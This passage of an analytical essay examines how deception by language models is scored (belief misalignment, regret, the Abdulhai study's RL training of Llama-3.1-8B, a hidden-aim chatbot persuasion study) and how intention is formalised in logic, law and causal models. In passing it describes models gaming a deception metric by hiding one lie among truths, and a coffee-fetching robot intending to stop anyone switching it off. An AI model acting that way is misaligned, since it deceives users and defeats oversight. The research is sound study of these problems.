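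Even the combined score accounts for only 14% of the variation in the nutrition ratings and 23% in the small talk, against 49% for the house sale. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute the weak nutrition result to ambiguity about how the listener interprets what he hears. It may also arise because a nutritionist can exaggerate for the patient's own good. If the patient ends up healthier, task regret is negative and the formula classifies the nutritionist as altruistic, but a rater might still consider the exaggeration deceptive.

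The speaker in this model always observes the true state, so none of the 1,500 interactions involves a speaker who is sincerely mistaken about the facts. The correlations therefore can't show whether raters would have judged such a speaker more leniently.

### Belief misalignment

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, drop the listener's decision and score only his beliefs. They describe a situation as a list of features, each true (1) or false (0). Belief misalignment is

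(‖φ − bₙ‖ − ‖φ − b₀‖) / n

where φ is the list of true values, *b₀* and *bₙ* are the listener's beliefs before the first message and after the last, and *n* is the number of messages from the speaker. The double bars mean the total error: take the difference between belief and truth for each feature, ignore its sign, and add up the results.

The house in the study isn't big, has a garage, isn't in a quiet neighbourhood, has a basement and has no backyard, so its five feature values φ are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. Suppose the buyer starts with a belief of 0.5 on every feature, which gives a total error of 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. If he then assigns probability 0.9 to whatever the seller tells him, a false statement raises the error on that feature from 0.5 to 0.9, and a true one lowers it to 0.1.

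| What the seller says in one message | Buyer's total error afterwards | Belief misalignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about the features | 2.5 | 0 |
| The neighbourhood is quiet (false) | 2.9 | +0.4 |
| The neighbourhood is quiet (false) and there is a garage (true) | 2.5 | 0 |
| The neighbourhood is quiet (false), and the truth about the other four | 1.3 | −1.2 |

For a single message, the new measure equals the 2024 belief regret if accuracy means low total error, so it differs less from the old measure than its name suggests.

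The third row shows a weakness of adding up the features. The true statement about the garage cancels the lie about noise, even though a buyer who cares only about noise gains nothing from it. In the last row the seller looks very informative, even though she lied about the one thing the buyer wanted to know. Task regret would detect the lie if it changed his decision, which is a good reason to keep both parts of the 2024 measure.

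Dividing by the number of messages creates a further problem, because a liar can get a lower score by talking more. A lie that adds 0.4 to the buyer's error scores 0.4 in a one-message conversation, but only 0.04 in a ten-message conversation if the other nine messages don't affect his beliefs.

The score also does not depend on the seller's beliefs. If she is sincerely mistaken about the street, the buyer's total error rises from 2.5 to 2.9, just as it does when she lies.

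The scores for the misheard seller and the failed liar depend on how the researcher finds out what the buyer believes. The researcher can measure the real buyer's beliefs, or feed the seller's words to a simulated naive listener that starts with a belief of 0.5 and trusts what it reads.

| Seller | Score from the real buyer's beliefs | Score from a simulated naive listener |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lies and is believed | +0.4 | +0.4 |
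| Is sincerely mistaken | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Says "not quiet", but the buyer hears "quiet" | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Lies to a buyer who has heard the lorries | 0 | +0.4 |

Scoring with the simulated listener gives results that many people would consider better for the last two sellers. It classes the liar whom nobody believed as deceptive, but not the seller who told the truth over a bad line. It needs no information about intention, because the score depends only on the words spoken, not on whether the actual buyer heard them correctly or believed them. But this means the score no longer measures the effect on that buyer, and it still can't separate the liar from the seller who is mistaken.

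The 2025 study acknowledges that misalignment may overstate deception when a listener misreads the speaker, and understate it when the listener is sceptical. It avoids the problem by using a rational listener who takes statements at face value.

### Estimating what the listener believes

The calculation above assumes that someone knows the buyer's beliefs as probabilities. In the 2025 study, language models played both the speaker and the listener, and the researchers asked a language model to estimate the listener's beliefs from the conversation. Each feature's estimate had to be a single whole number, so the data can show whether the listener believes that the street is quiet, but not a move in probability from 0.5 to 0.9.

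Some of the study's examples suggest that these estimates are unreliable. In one, a charity worker talks at length about a planned community kitchen in Kenya but never admits that the charity has not yet helped 100 children. The study presents this as a case where belief misalignment detects an omission. The example's belief misalignment score is 0.25, while a count of deceptive statements gives zero.

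In the printed estimates, however, the donor already believed the claim about the 100 children before the conversation started, so that belief adds nothing to the score. The whole 0.25 comes from two changes after the worker's final message. The donor starts to believe, falsely, that the charity is new and has high administrative costs, and he stops believing that its next project is the kitchen, which the two have discussed throughout. It is hard to see how the omission could have caused either change, and the estimating model may have made a mistake.

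The same thing seems to happen in an example where a nutritionist tells a patient that regular exercise is one of the most effective ways to boost energy. The patient, who would rather not exercise, believed this at the start but apparently doesn't at the end, and this change accounts for half of the nutritionist's deception score. Perhaps the estimating model's output reflected what the patient wanted to do rather than what he thought was true.

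Predicting the beliefs of real people is probably harder. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain to talk to a chatbot about everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. Some of the chatbots had a hidden aim, either harmful or benign. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100. Language models' predictions of how far people's beliefs had moved correlated with the actual shifts at only about 0.3 to 0.5. Some models consistently overestimated the shifts, and others underestimated them.

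These results don't apply directly to simulated buyers, because it should be easier to tell whether a simulated buyer believes that a house has a garage than how far a person has changed their mind about risky investments. But anyone measuring belief misalignment in conversations with real users would face the harder problem. They would also need a list of true answers, and there is no agreed answer for some of the statements that Shen and colleagues used, such as "Overworking can improve life outcomes".

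They also found that scores from four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation and persuasion did not track how far people's beliefs had moved, which supports measuring effects separately from tactics. Manipulative language is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for a chatbot to change people's minds.

### Twenty raters and sixty dialogues

The 2025 study compared the judgements of 20 human raters with five automated scores on 60 dialogues, 15 from each of four tasks. The tasks were a house showing, nutrition advice, a request for a charitable donation, and a negotiation in which two agents bargained over how to divide some books, hats and balls.

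| Score | What it measures | Correlation with human ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief misalignment | Change in the listener's total error | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | Size of the changes in the listener's beliefs | 0.738 |
| Deception count | Share of messages that a language model judges deceptive | 0.672 |
| Falsehood count | Share of messages that a language model judges false | 0.609 |
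| Deception rating | A language model's average rating of each message | 0.584 |

"Regret" here is a different quantity from the regret of 2024, although the 2025 study presents it as following the earlier work. It measures how much the listener's beliefs change from one message to the next, whether they become more or less accurate, and it involves no reward. In one printed example, a seller tells a buyer the truth about a house, and the buyer goes from two false beliefs to none. The estimates of the buyer's beliefs change by 2, 3 and 1, giving an average of 2, which is near the top of the usual range for house sales (0 to 2.5). Belief misalignment for the same conversation is (0 − 2) / 3 ≈ −0.67, which correctly marks the seller as informative.

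In this table, belief misalignment beats a regret score that treats teaching and misleading alike, so the result tells us little about how the 2024 combined measure would have done. Regret's 0.738 is also surprisingly high for so crude a score. Perhaps large changes of belief in these 60 dialogues were mostly for the worse, or perhaps raters were suspicious of any very persuasive speaker.

The gap between the top two scores could easily be chance. If the sample is the 60 dialogues, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.67 to 0.87 for misalignment and 0.60 to 0.84 for regret. Even the lowest score's interval, about 0.39 to 0.73, overlaps with the highest score's. Because all five scores come from the same dialogues, testing the differences directly could be more sensitive than comparing the intervals, but it would require the scores for each dialogue. The 0.788 is also not clearly an improvement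 on the 0.70 from 2024. The dialogues were different, and if the researchers averaged several people's ratings of each dialogue, that alone would tend to raise the correlation.

The bottom three scores all refer to the speaker's intention, and they agreed less well with raters than the two that refer only to the listener. For the deception count and the deception rating, the researchers asked the judging model whether each response was *intended* to deceive, and for the falsehood count they asked whether it gave *deliberately* false information. This is weak evidence that raters ignore intention, because the bottom three scores are also based on single messages, so they can miss an impression that builds up over a conversation, and the judging model may be bad at recognising intention.

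It is harder to establish what the human raters had in mind, because the study's appendices include the questions for the judging model and the instructions for the speakers, but not the instructions for the raters. It is unclear whether raters saw the true features of the house, or knew that some sellers had instructions to lie. Someone who reads only the conversation can't tell whether "quiet" is false and has to judge the seller by how she talks, while someone who sees the facts can check her claims and will probably assume that she knows the facts too. A high correlation between the ratings and the buyer's error would mean something different in each case.

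### Training against the score

The best argument for leaving intent out is that developers can train models on an effect-based score. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. This requires a reward that can be computed after every conversation. In the house sale, the experimenters can compute one without deciding whether the seller has intentions, because they wrote the list of true features and can use a language model to estimate the buyer's beliefs. A penalty for *intended* misleading would need a reliable test of intention, and a model that misled buyers in ways the test missed would not be penalised.

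The 2025 study trained Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, in this way. Meta's instruction-following version scored 0.49 for belief misalignment on the house sale. The version trained to lower the score reached 0.11, a fall of 77.6%, but its success at the sales task also fell, from 0.53 to 0.40. Training the model instead to imitate a filtered set of dialogues lowered misalignment only to 0.25 but kept task success at 0.52. Telling models to be truthful did not reliably lower the score.

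Shkolnikov, who thinks that deceit requires intent, accepts much of this argument. He grants that a broad behavioural definition can be useful for classifying risks, and points out that old poker programs cost gamblers money regardless of what was going on inside them. But he objects to using such a definition to explain *why* a model misled someone.

The size of the improvement is hard to interpret because the published scores are rescaled. Raw scores for the house sale generally run from −1 to 0.5, and the researchers converted them to a scale from 0 to 1. If they did this in the simplest way, a conversation that leaves the buyer exactly as wrong as before scores about 0.67, and the published scores of 0.49 and 0.11 correspond to raw scores of about −0.27 and −0.84. Buyers would then have left the conversation better informed on average even before training, and much better informed after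 it. That would still be a worthwhile improvement, but it wouldn't mean that training had removed 77.6% of the deception.

The study's headline figure of 43% for models trained on human feedback has a similar problem. The abstract of *Deception in Dialogue*, the version of the study on the ICLR machine-learning conference's website, presents it as a rate of deception, while the project page describes it as a distance from the truth. Both descriptions are wrong, because the figure is a rescaled change in error.

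A more general concern is that the researchers assessed the trained model with the same score they had trained it to lower. Human ratings agreed with that score, but the rated dialogues came from models that had not been trained against it. Training could teach a model to exploit the weaknesses described above rather than to deceive less, for example by surrounding one important lie with several unimportant truths, or by using phrases that cause errors in the model that estimates the buyer's beliefs. A simple check would be to ask people to rate the trained model's conversations.

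Leaving out the speaker's beliefs causes little trouble in this experiment, because the experimenters tell the seller the facts. Outside the experiment, a model's information is often uncertain. Suppose a seller thinks there is a 60% chance that the street is quiet, and the buyer puts the probability at 0.5. If she says flatly that it is quiet, the buyer's estimate rises to 0.9. His expected error on that feature falls from 0.5 to 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42, so training on this score would reward her for sounding more certain than she is. This happens because the score uses absolute errors. With squared errors, the same statement would raise the expected error from 0.25 to 0.33, and training would penalise it. A developer could therefore discourage this kind of overconfidence by changing the formula, without establishing what the seller intended.

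## How can intention be defined precisely enough to calculate?

A training penalty for intentionally misleading people would need a formula for what the speaker was trying to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention begins with three senses of the word. Someone selling a house may intend to show it on Tuesday, which is an intention for the future. She may call the street quiet in order to sell the house, which is the intention *with which* she acts. And she may knock over a vase intentionally rather than by accident. Whether she is deceiving a buyer depends on the intention with which she speaks. But the early formal theories in AI dealt mainly with intentions for the future, because researchers wanted to build machines that make plans and stick to them.

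### Commitment to a plan

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) treated intentions as parts of partial plans. An intention settles what the agent will do, and so limits what else the agent can plan. A seller may want to be both at the house and at the beach at noon on Tuesday, but she can't sensibly intend both. Once she intends to be at the house, she has to work out how to get there. She may not even want to go. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) points out that people intend to exercise without wanting to.

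*Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) turned parts of Bratman's theory into a logic that builds intention from beliefs and goals. It defines an intention as a persistent goal. Roughly, the agent believes something is not yet true, wants it to become true, and keeps this goal until she believes she has achieved it or that it is impossible. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) calls such an agent fanatically committed. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, and BDI logics usually take all three as primitives instead of defining intention.

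These logics capture how an intention persists beyond a single utterance. A seller who intends the buyer to think the street is quiet will watch his face and try something else if he looks doubtful. The logics handle side effects less well. Suppose the seller knows that the buyer's friend will believe the street is quiet if and only if the buyer does. If a logic extends an agent's intentions to whatever she believes to be equivalent, it implies that the seller intends to mislead the friend too. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues that this inference is too strong, and that even a recent theory designed to limit it counts too many side effects as intended.

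A more basic difficulty for AI is that these frameworks don't easily accommodate statistical learning, which Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give as their reason for taking a different approach in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. With a logic that has a primitive operator for intention, we can work out what follows if the seller intends something, but not whether she does. That is enough for a programmer who builds an agent with an explicit list of intentions, but nobody writes such a list for a language model, whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted in training. Cohen and Levesque define intention rather than treating it as primitive, but someone still has to supply the goals. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also point out that this logic can't represent utilities or what an agent would have done if things had been different.

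Researchers have not agreed on a replacement. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a consensus definition as an open problem and notes that a standard textbook on multi-agent systems called the attempt to find one "the road to hell".

### What the law requires

Courts have to decide what people intended without a formula, and *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) uses their decisions as a guide to what a formula should do. Criminal law grades states of mind. The example of the buyer's friend, who hears about the lovely quiet street over dinner, illustrates the main grades. The names in brackets are from the American Model Penal Code.

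| Grade | The speaker's state of mind | The seller and the friend's false belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct intent (purpose) | She aims at the result | She hopes to sell the friend the flat next door |
| Oblique intent (knowledge) | She doesn't aim at it but knows it is practically certain | She knows that the buyer tells this friend everything |
| Recklessness | She knowingly takes a serious and unjustifiable risk of it | She thinks he may well repeat it, and doesn't care |
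| Negligence | She should have been aware of the risk | It never occurs to her, though he has said that his friend is house-hunting too |

Ashton lists twelve requirements for a definition of intention. The more obvious ones are that the agent must have had a choice, acted, and foreseen the result as an effect of the act. Others come from awkward cases. An intended result need not be likely, because an assassin who shoots from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill. The necessary means to an intended end are also intended. In an English case of 1960, for example, a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court held that he intended to corrupt a public official. Intention depends on what the agent believed, even if no reasonable person would have believed it, and it doesn't depend on success. Someone who plants a dud bomb believing that it works has the same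 intention as someone whose bomb explodes.

Ashton's own definition of direct intent shows how easily these grades can be confused. It requires a choice, a result that the agent could observe or infer, a foreseeable causal link, and an aim. The aim can be explicit or *implicit*, and an implicit aim requires only that some other available action was less likely to produce the result. Anyone who drives to work could foreseeably cause an accident and would be less likely to cause one by staying at home, so under a literal reading every commuter directly intends to crash. Ashton asks whether the implicit version is too strong, and notes that a car that followed it might never leave the garage. He defends it as a description of how courts infer aims from evidence. It may be that, but as a definition it counts recklessness, and even ordinary acceptable risk, as direct intent.

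The implicit version considers only how an action changes the chance of a result, not whether the agent acted *because* of that change. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) uses a definition by the legal philosopher R. A. Duff that includes the agent's reason for acting. An agent acts with the intention of producing a result if she wants it, believes that the act might produce it, and acts because of that belief. The paper considers whether this could apply to systems that learn which actions are rewarded without ever predicting their consequences. If training rewards a result, and the actions that produce it become more frequent, then the system arguably wants the result and acts on something like a belief, though the paper concedes that this may stretch the word "belief" too far. It also quotes a simple test, under which an agent intends an effect if she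 would consider the action a failure without it. The seller's lie fails if the buyer still expects noise, but not if his friend never hears about the street.

### Holding an outcome fixed

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's counterfactual test reaches the same verdicts by calculation. They define it in two stages. An agent *intends to affect* a set of variables O by doing *a* if there is a set O′ that contains O, such that

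EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*, with O′ held at the values that *a* would give it)

for some alternative action *a′*, and no smaller set that is part of O′ would do. EU is the expected utility by the agent's own lights. The idea is to give the agent the effects of her action for free and see whether she still has a reason to act.

In the earlier example, the seller gets 10 units for a sale. The probability of a sale is 0.6 if the buyer thinks the street is quiet and 0.2 if he knows it is noisy. Lying takes away 1 unit, so the seller's expected value is 5 if she lies and 2 if she tells the truth.

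| What is held as the lie would leave it | Value of telling the truth | At least as good as lying (5)? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2 | No |
| The friend's belief | 2 | No |
| The buyer's belief | 6 | Yes |
| The sale | 6 | Yes |
| The buyer's belief and the friend's belief | 6 | Yes, but the buyer's belief is enough |

She therefore intends to affect the buyer's belief and the sale that it leads to. The last row shows why the set has to be minimal. Without that condition, any irrelevant effect could count as intended if it were grouped with an effect that matters.

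Whether an outcome counts as intended depends on which alternatives the action is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave this choice open by comparing the action only with a *reference set* of alternatives. In one of their examples, a man chooses between two jobs that both pay $1,000, one that would impress his girlfriend and one that would please his parents. The money is worth 5 to him, impressing his girlfriend 3 and pleasing his parents 2, while working itself is worth −1. He takes the job that impresses his girlfriend, which is worth 7 in total. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, because not working would be at least as good only if he got both outcomes anyway. If the alternative is the other job, he intends only to impress her, since he would have earned the money either way. Both answers seem right, but for different questions.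 Similarly, someone who asks why the seller said "quiet" may be comparing it with saying "noisy" or with saying nothing, and should specify which.

The second stage identifies which value of the variable the agent intends. An agent *intends to bring about* a particular value if she intends to affect the variable, thinks that the value is possible given her action, and expects no other possible value to be better for her. For example, a surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but she intends the patient to survive, not to die.

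Ward and colleagues illustrate two faults in this second stage with a system that recommends films and gains utility when the user keeps watching. The user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the system but one it can't influence. Because the definition picks out the best possible value, the system intends the user to "watch" while asleep, so an agent can intend something it has no power over. By the definition, the system also doesn't intend the ordinary watching that its recommendations cause, because that is only second best. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner saw part of this problem themselves. On their definition, someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win only the top prize, and they suggest that "hopes" may be a better word when outcomes are very uncertain.

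### One outcome, several reasons, particular circumstances

Ward and colleagues, some of whom wrote the 2023 paper with the umpire and the submarines, keep the idea of holding effects fixed but apply it to particular outcomes. They build their definition in three steps.

In the simplest version, an agent who chose an action intended an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good for the agent, had it been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. Suppose the payout is worth 100 to him, losing the garage is worth −60, and destroying the car is worth −5, so the fire is worth 35 overall. If he were guaranteed the payout without the fire, leaving the garage alone would be worth 100, which is better than 35, so he intended to get the payout. If the car were going to be destroyed whatever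 he did, leaving the garage alone would be worth −5 and he would still start the fire. He therefore didn't intend to destroy the car, though he knew that he would.

This version fails when an agent has more reasons than she needs. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter. Suppose each of these three benefits is worth 6 to her, the newsletter is worth nothing and the donation costs 10, so giving is worth 8. If she could have any one benefit for free, keeping her money would be worth only 6, and she would still give. Under the simple version, she intended none of them. The next version counts an outcome as intended if it belongs to a minimal group, which is a group that would stop her giving if she had all of it for free, but not if any part were missing. Any two of the benefits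 are worth 12, which is enough to stop her giving, so each benefit belongs to a minimal group. The newsletter belongs to none, because any group that would stop her giving would still do so without it.

The last refinement deals with outcomes that occur by chance. A spy sends signals to lead enemy submarines into a minefield, which may lie to the east or the west. Sometimes the signal doesn't arrive, and the submarine picks a direction at random. If it picks the minefield, the spy gets what he wanted, but his signal didn't cause it. The definition therefore has to specify the circumstances in which an outcome is intended, and keep that set of circumstances minimal as well.

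Put together, and in slightly simplified notation, an agent following policy π intentionally causes an outcome in given circumstances if the outcome belongs to a set **Y**, and the circumstances belong to the set **W** attached to it, such that for some alternative policy π′

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with **Y** held in **W** as π would leave it]

and no smaller choice of **Y** or **W** would satisfy this. U is the agent's total utility, and the probabilities come from the agent's own picture of the world. The formula covers only one decision, but the decision can be the choice of a policy for a whole conversation.

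Their robot surgeon example shows how this replaces the search for the best outcome. If surgery saves the patient one time in five, he will certainly die without it, and his life is worth 100, then operating has an expected value of 20. Withholding surgery would have the same expected value if he survived without it in exactly the circumstances where surgery would have saved him, so the robot intentionally causes his survival in those circumstances. Guaranteeing his death in the other circumstances would add no value, so the minimality condition excludes those deaths from what the robot intends.

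The requirement to use the agent's own causal diagram deals with a case that has troubled philosophers since Chisholm proposed it in 1966. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and is so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian. In Louis's diagram the pedestrian and the uncle are different people, and no arrow leads from hitting the pedestrian to his uncle's death.

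| Case | Intended | Not intended | What settles it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Garage fire | The payout | Destroying Alice's car | Guaranteeing the outcome |
| Donation | All three benefits | The newsletter | Minimal sets of outcomes |
| Spy | Leading the submarine to the mines | Its wandering there by chance | Minimal sets of circumstances |
| Robot surgeon | The patient's survival | The patient's death | Outcomes in place of variables |
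| Louis | Killing his uncle as planned | Killing the pedestrian | The agent's own beliefs |

### Where the minimal sets go wrong

The minimality condition is the main thing that separates reasons from side effects, but it sometimes excludes outcomes that a person does intend. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a student who studies to get good grades, which will also get her a job. Studying lowers her utility by 1, and the grades and the job each raise it by 10. If she were guaranteed the grades without studying, she would get the job too and would stop studying. If she were guaranteed only the job, she would still study for the grades. The grades alone therefore form a minimal set, and under the definition she doesn't intend to get the job. The result changes if the model includes a separate variable for her sense of accomplishment and assigns the first 10 units of utility to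 that instead of to the grades. Ward and colleagues' definition keeps the minimality condition, so the same calculation applies to it.

Limiting the circumstances has the odder consequence that the house seller can tell every buyer the same lie for the same reason, yet intentionally cause only some of their false beliefs. Suppose she thinks two in ten buyers will buy whatever they think of the street, four in ten will buy only if they think it is quiet, and four in ten will never buy. She can't tell them apart, so she tells them all that it is quiet, and they all believe her. If the persuadable buyers were going to think the street quiet anyway, telling the truth would be worth 6 and lying only 5. The minimal set therefore contains only the persuadable buyers, so if today's buyer would never have bought, she did not intentionally cause his false belief.

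That can't be an accurate account of her state of mind, and it fits poorly with Ashton's requirement that intention not depend on success. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's cruder notion of intending to affect a variable avoids this problem because it holds the buyer's belief fixed in every circumstance. One repair would be to add back every circumstance in which her words cause the same belief and which she could not distinguish from the others when she spoke. This would still exclude the case where the submarine enters the minefield by chance, since the spy's signal didn't cause it to.

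Whether someone intends an outcome also depends on the variables in the model. In a variant of the trolley problem, the side track loops back to the main one, so the five people are saved only because hitting the man on the loop stops the trolley. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the person who pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, the person intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this, and think the single variable suits someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

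The same choice arises over whether to use one variable or two for the buyer's belief that the street is quiet and his being wrong about it. With one variable, the seller intends him to be wrong, but with two she doesn't, because the sale depends only on what he believes. Two variables seem better here, since she merely tolerates his being wrong.

Finally, the search can require a lot of computation, since a model with 20 variables has over a million sets of variables to check. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that the general problem belongs to a class thought to be harder than NP-complete problems. They also note that few outcomes usually matter to an agent. If at most three of the 20 variables matter, there are only 1,350 sets to check. Ward and colleagues' version also has to search through sets of circumstances for each variable, which can add back much of the computation this avoids.

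### Reading intention from behaviour

All this requires knowing the agent's beliefs and utilities. Ward and colleagues also give a *behavioural* version that needs neither. It treats the agent as a rule that assigns a policy to each possible version of the world, including versions in which an experimenter has fixed some of the outcomes. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if fixing it, as part of a minimal set of outcomes, changes the agent's policy. For example, an experimenter could arrange for a buyer to believe that the street is quiet whatever the seller says, make sure the seller knows this, and see whether she still says "quiet".

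They prove that the two versions agree if the agent meets two conditions. It must be *robustly optimal*, meaning that it chooses a policy with the highest expected utility in every altered version of the world. It must also depart from the alternative policy only when it strictly gains by doing so.

In the proof, fixing outcomes at the values that the lie would produce doesn't change the value of lying. If the seller then switches to the truth, and she always does what is best for her, the truth must be worth at least as much in the altered world as the lie was in the original one, which is the inequality in the subjective definition. Conversely, if the inequality holds strictly, an optimal agent must switch. If the two sides are equal, the second condition makes her switch.

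Both conditions can fail in ordinary cases. A seller who doesn't mind lying at all gets 6 from the lie, and once the buyer's belief is fixed, she also gets 6 from the truth. She may keep saying "quiet" out of habit, in which case the behavioural test would miss an intention that the subjective definition detects. A seller may also change her behaviour for the wrong reason. If the experimenter tells her that the buyer has already made up his mind about the street, she may suspect that he has talked to the neighbours and become honest for fear of being caught. Fixing the belief has then changed something else she cares about. Rewording a prompt can cause the same problem when researchers try the test on a language model.

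*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates the test as a practical question, whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome had been guaranteed, and calls the definition behavioural rather than mentalistic. That description fits the second version better than the first, because the subjective definition is about beliefs and utilities. Under the theorem, behaviour can substitute for these only when the agent is close to an ideal maximiser, and Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far this holds for language models.

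### Instrumental goals

The definition covers means as well as ends, which matters because misleading someone is usually a means to something else. Bob would rather have kept his garage, but he intended it to burn, because he would have had no need to start the fire if the garage were going to burn down anyway. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that fetches coffee. It has to get the beans, operate the machine, and stop anyone from switching it off before it has finished. If any of these steps were guaranteed to happen anyway, the robot could leave it out of its plan, so it intends all three.

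AI safety researchers call such steps *instrumental goals*. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the 2024 paper, had already defined them formally with other colleagues. Under that definition, an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if its optimal policies would do better or worse when the agent's decision affected that variable differently and everything else stayed the same. Intention is about why an agent chose its policy, whereas an incentive is about what would be useful to it. But Ward and colleagues prove that both correspond to the same kind of path in a causal diagram. If an agent intentionally causes an outcome, a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. Conversely, for any diagram with such a path, some set of probabilities and utilities makes the outcome intended.

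The first result confirms the rule applied earlier to the house sale: an effect can be part of the seller's reason for speaking only if it lies on such a path. By a related theorem, an agent who intentionally causes an outcome must be an actual cause of it in the agent's own picture of the world. Nobody can therefore intentionally cause what they think they can't affect, which fixes the problem with the sleeping viewer.

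### Side effects that the agent knows about

Under every version of the counterfactual test, Bob did not intend to destroy Alice's car. Most people might accept that about a car. Ashton uses a harder case, from the Law Commission of England and Wales, in which a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He has nothing against the passengers, but knows they will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes. A companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021), calculates the result for Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition and for an earlier one by Kleiman-Weiner and others. Under both, the man intended to get the insurance money. He did not intend to kill anyone, because he would have planted the bomb even if it had made no difference to whether the passengers died.

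The law doesn't let him off. In England and Wales a jury may find that a defendant had the intention for murder if death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and he knew it. Ashton adds this kind of intent to the causal models with a threshold C, a probability close to 1. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if

P(side effect | action) > C, or P(side effect | action and intended outcome) > C

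The second condition covers unreliable bombs. If the bomb has a 1.5% chance of exploding, the passengers will probably survive, and the first probability is only 0.015. But the bomber gets his money only if the plane blows up, and in that case the passengers are certain to die, so the second probability is 1. Without this condition, a bomber could avoid being found to have intended the deaths by using a less reliable bomb.

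The formula is easier to apply than the definition of direct intent because it doesn't mention utility. Someone must still establish that the agent intended something, but not how much the agent wanted it. Under a separate clause, the side effect can't be a variable that the agent was directly trying to influence. This protects the robot surgeon, whose patient dies four times out of five.

The definition also counts too many side effects as intended. Ashton notes that it implies the bomber obliquely intends not to go shopping that day. As printed, the formula doesn't require the action to make a difference to the side effect, though Ashton's verbal definition does. Taken literally, it implies that the bomber also obliquely intends the sun to rise. Courts don't give a number for the threshold C either, only the phrase "virtual certainty". If the buyer is 95% likely to repeat what the seller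 tells him, she obliquely intends to mislead his friend if C is 0.9 but not if it is 0.99.

Law and ordinary speech don't fully settle whether a definition of deception should include such cases. Ashton cites a reading of the English civil wrong of deceit under which a person who makes a false statement need not aim to make the listener act on it, as long as she knows that he almost certainly will. Everyday usage is less consistent, because people's willingness to call a known side effect intentional depends on whether it is harmful.

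For misleading in particular, oblique intent gives some results that are hard to accept. The teacher with the simplified picture of the atom doesn't aim at her pupils' false beliefs, so she doesn't intend them on the counterfactual test. She does intend them on the oblique definition, because she knows they will follow, and a rule that counted oblique intent as enough for deception would make her a deceiver. Criminal law faces the same problem with surgeons, who knowingly injure people to cure them. It excuses them through separate doctrines, such as necessity, without changing its definition of intent. A definition of deception that included known side effects would need a similar excuse for teachers, while one that excluded them would need another way to cover a speaker who knows her words will mislead the listener but says them for a reason unrelated to the listener's beliefs.

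## How is intention built into a definition of deception?

Logicians included intention in definitions of deception well before anyone tried to score chatbots for deception. They generally treated intention and belief as basic concepts and worked out how the two combine. One group that models deception as a game left intention out at first and added it a year later. Under all of these definitions, something either counts as deception or doesn't, so anyone who wants to add intention to a graded score, such as regret or belief misalignment, still has to decide how.

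### Lies, bullshit and deception

Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, use a logic with three operators, for what an agent believes, what she intends and what she communicates to someone else. With S for the speaker and L for the listener, their main definition of a lie is

Lie(q) = Says(S, q) ∧ Believes(S, not q) ∧ Intends(S, Believes(L, q))

where ∧ means "and". The seller who knows about the traffic meets all three conditions when she says that the street is quiet. A seller who has no idea whether it is quiet doesn't lie by this definition, because she doesn't believe the opposite of what she says. Sakama and colleagues call this bullshit, after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. They prove that anyone who says something in order to be believed is either sincere, lying or bullshitting, depending on whether she believes it, believes the opposite or believes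 neither.

A liar doesn't always expect the listener to believe her. In an example that Sakama and colleagues borrow from Mahon, a crime boss knows that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent, and tells him that there are no informants in the organisation. The boss can't intend the agent to believe this, but he can intend the agent to believe that the boss believes it. Sakama and colleagues define such lies separately. A seller might tell one to a buyer who has already heard the lorries, hoping he will think she never noticed them. If the lie works, he has a true belief about the street and a false one about her. A score based only on the features of the house would miss the false belief.

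People also lie to get someone to draw a conclusion. A woman who falsely tells a telephone salesperson that she has something on the stove may not care whether he believes her, as long as he concludes that she can't talk. In such a lie, the speaker intends the listener to draw the conclusion and thinks the false statement will bring that about.

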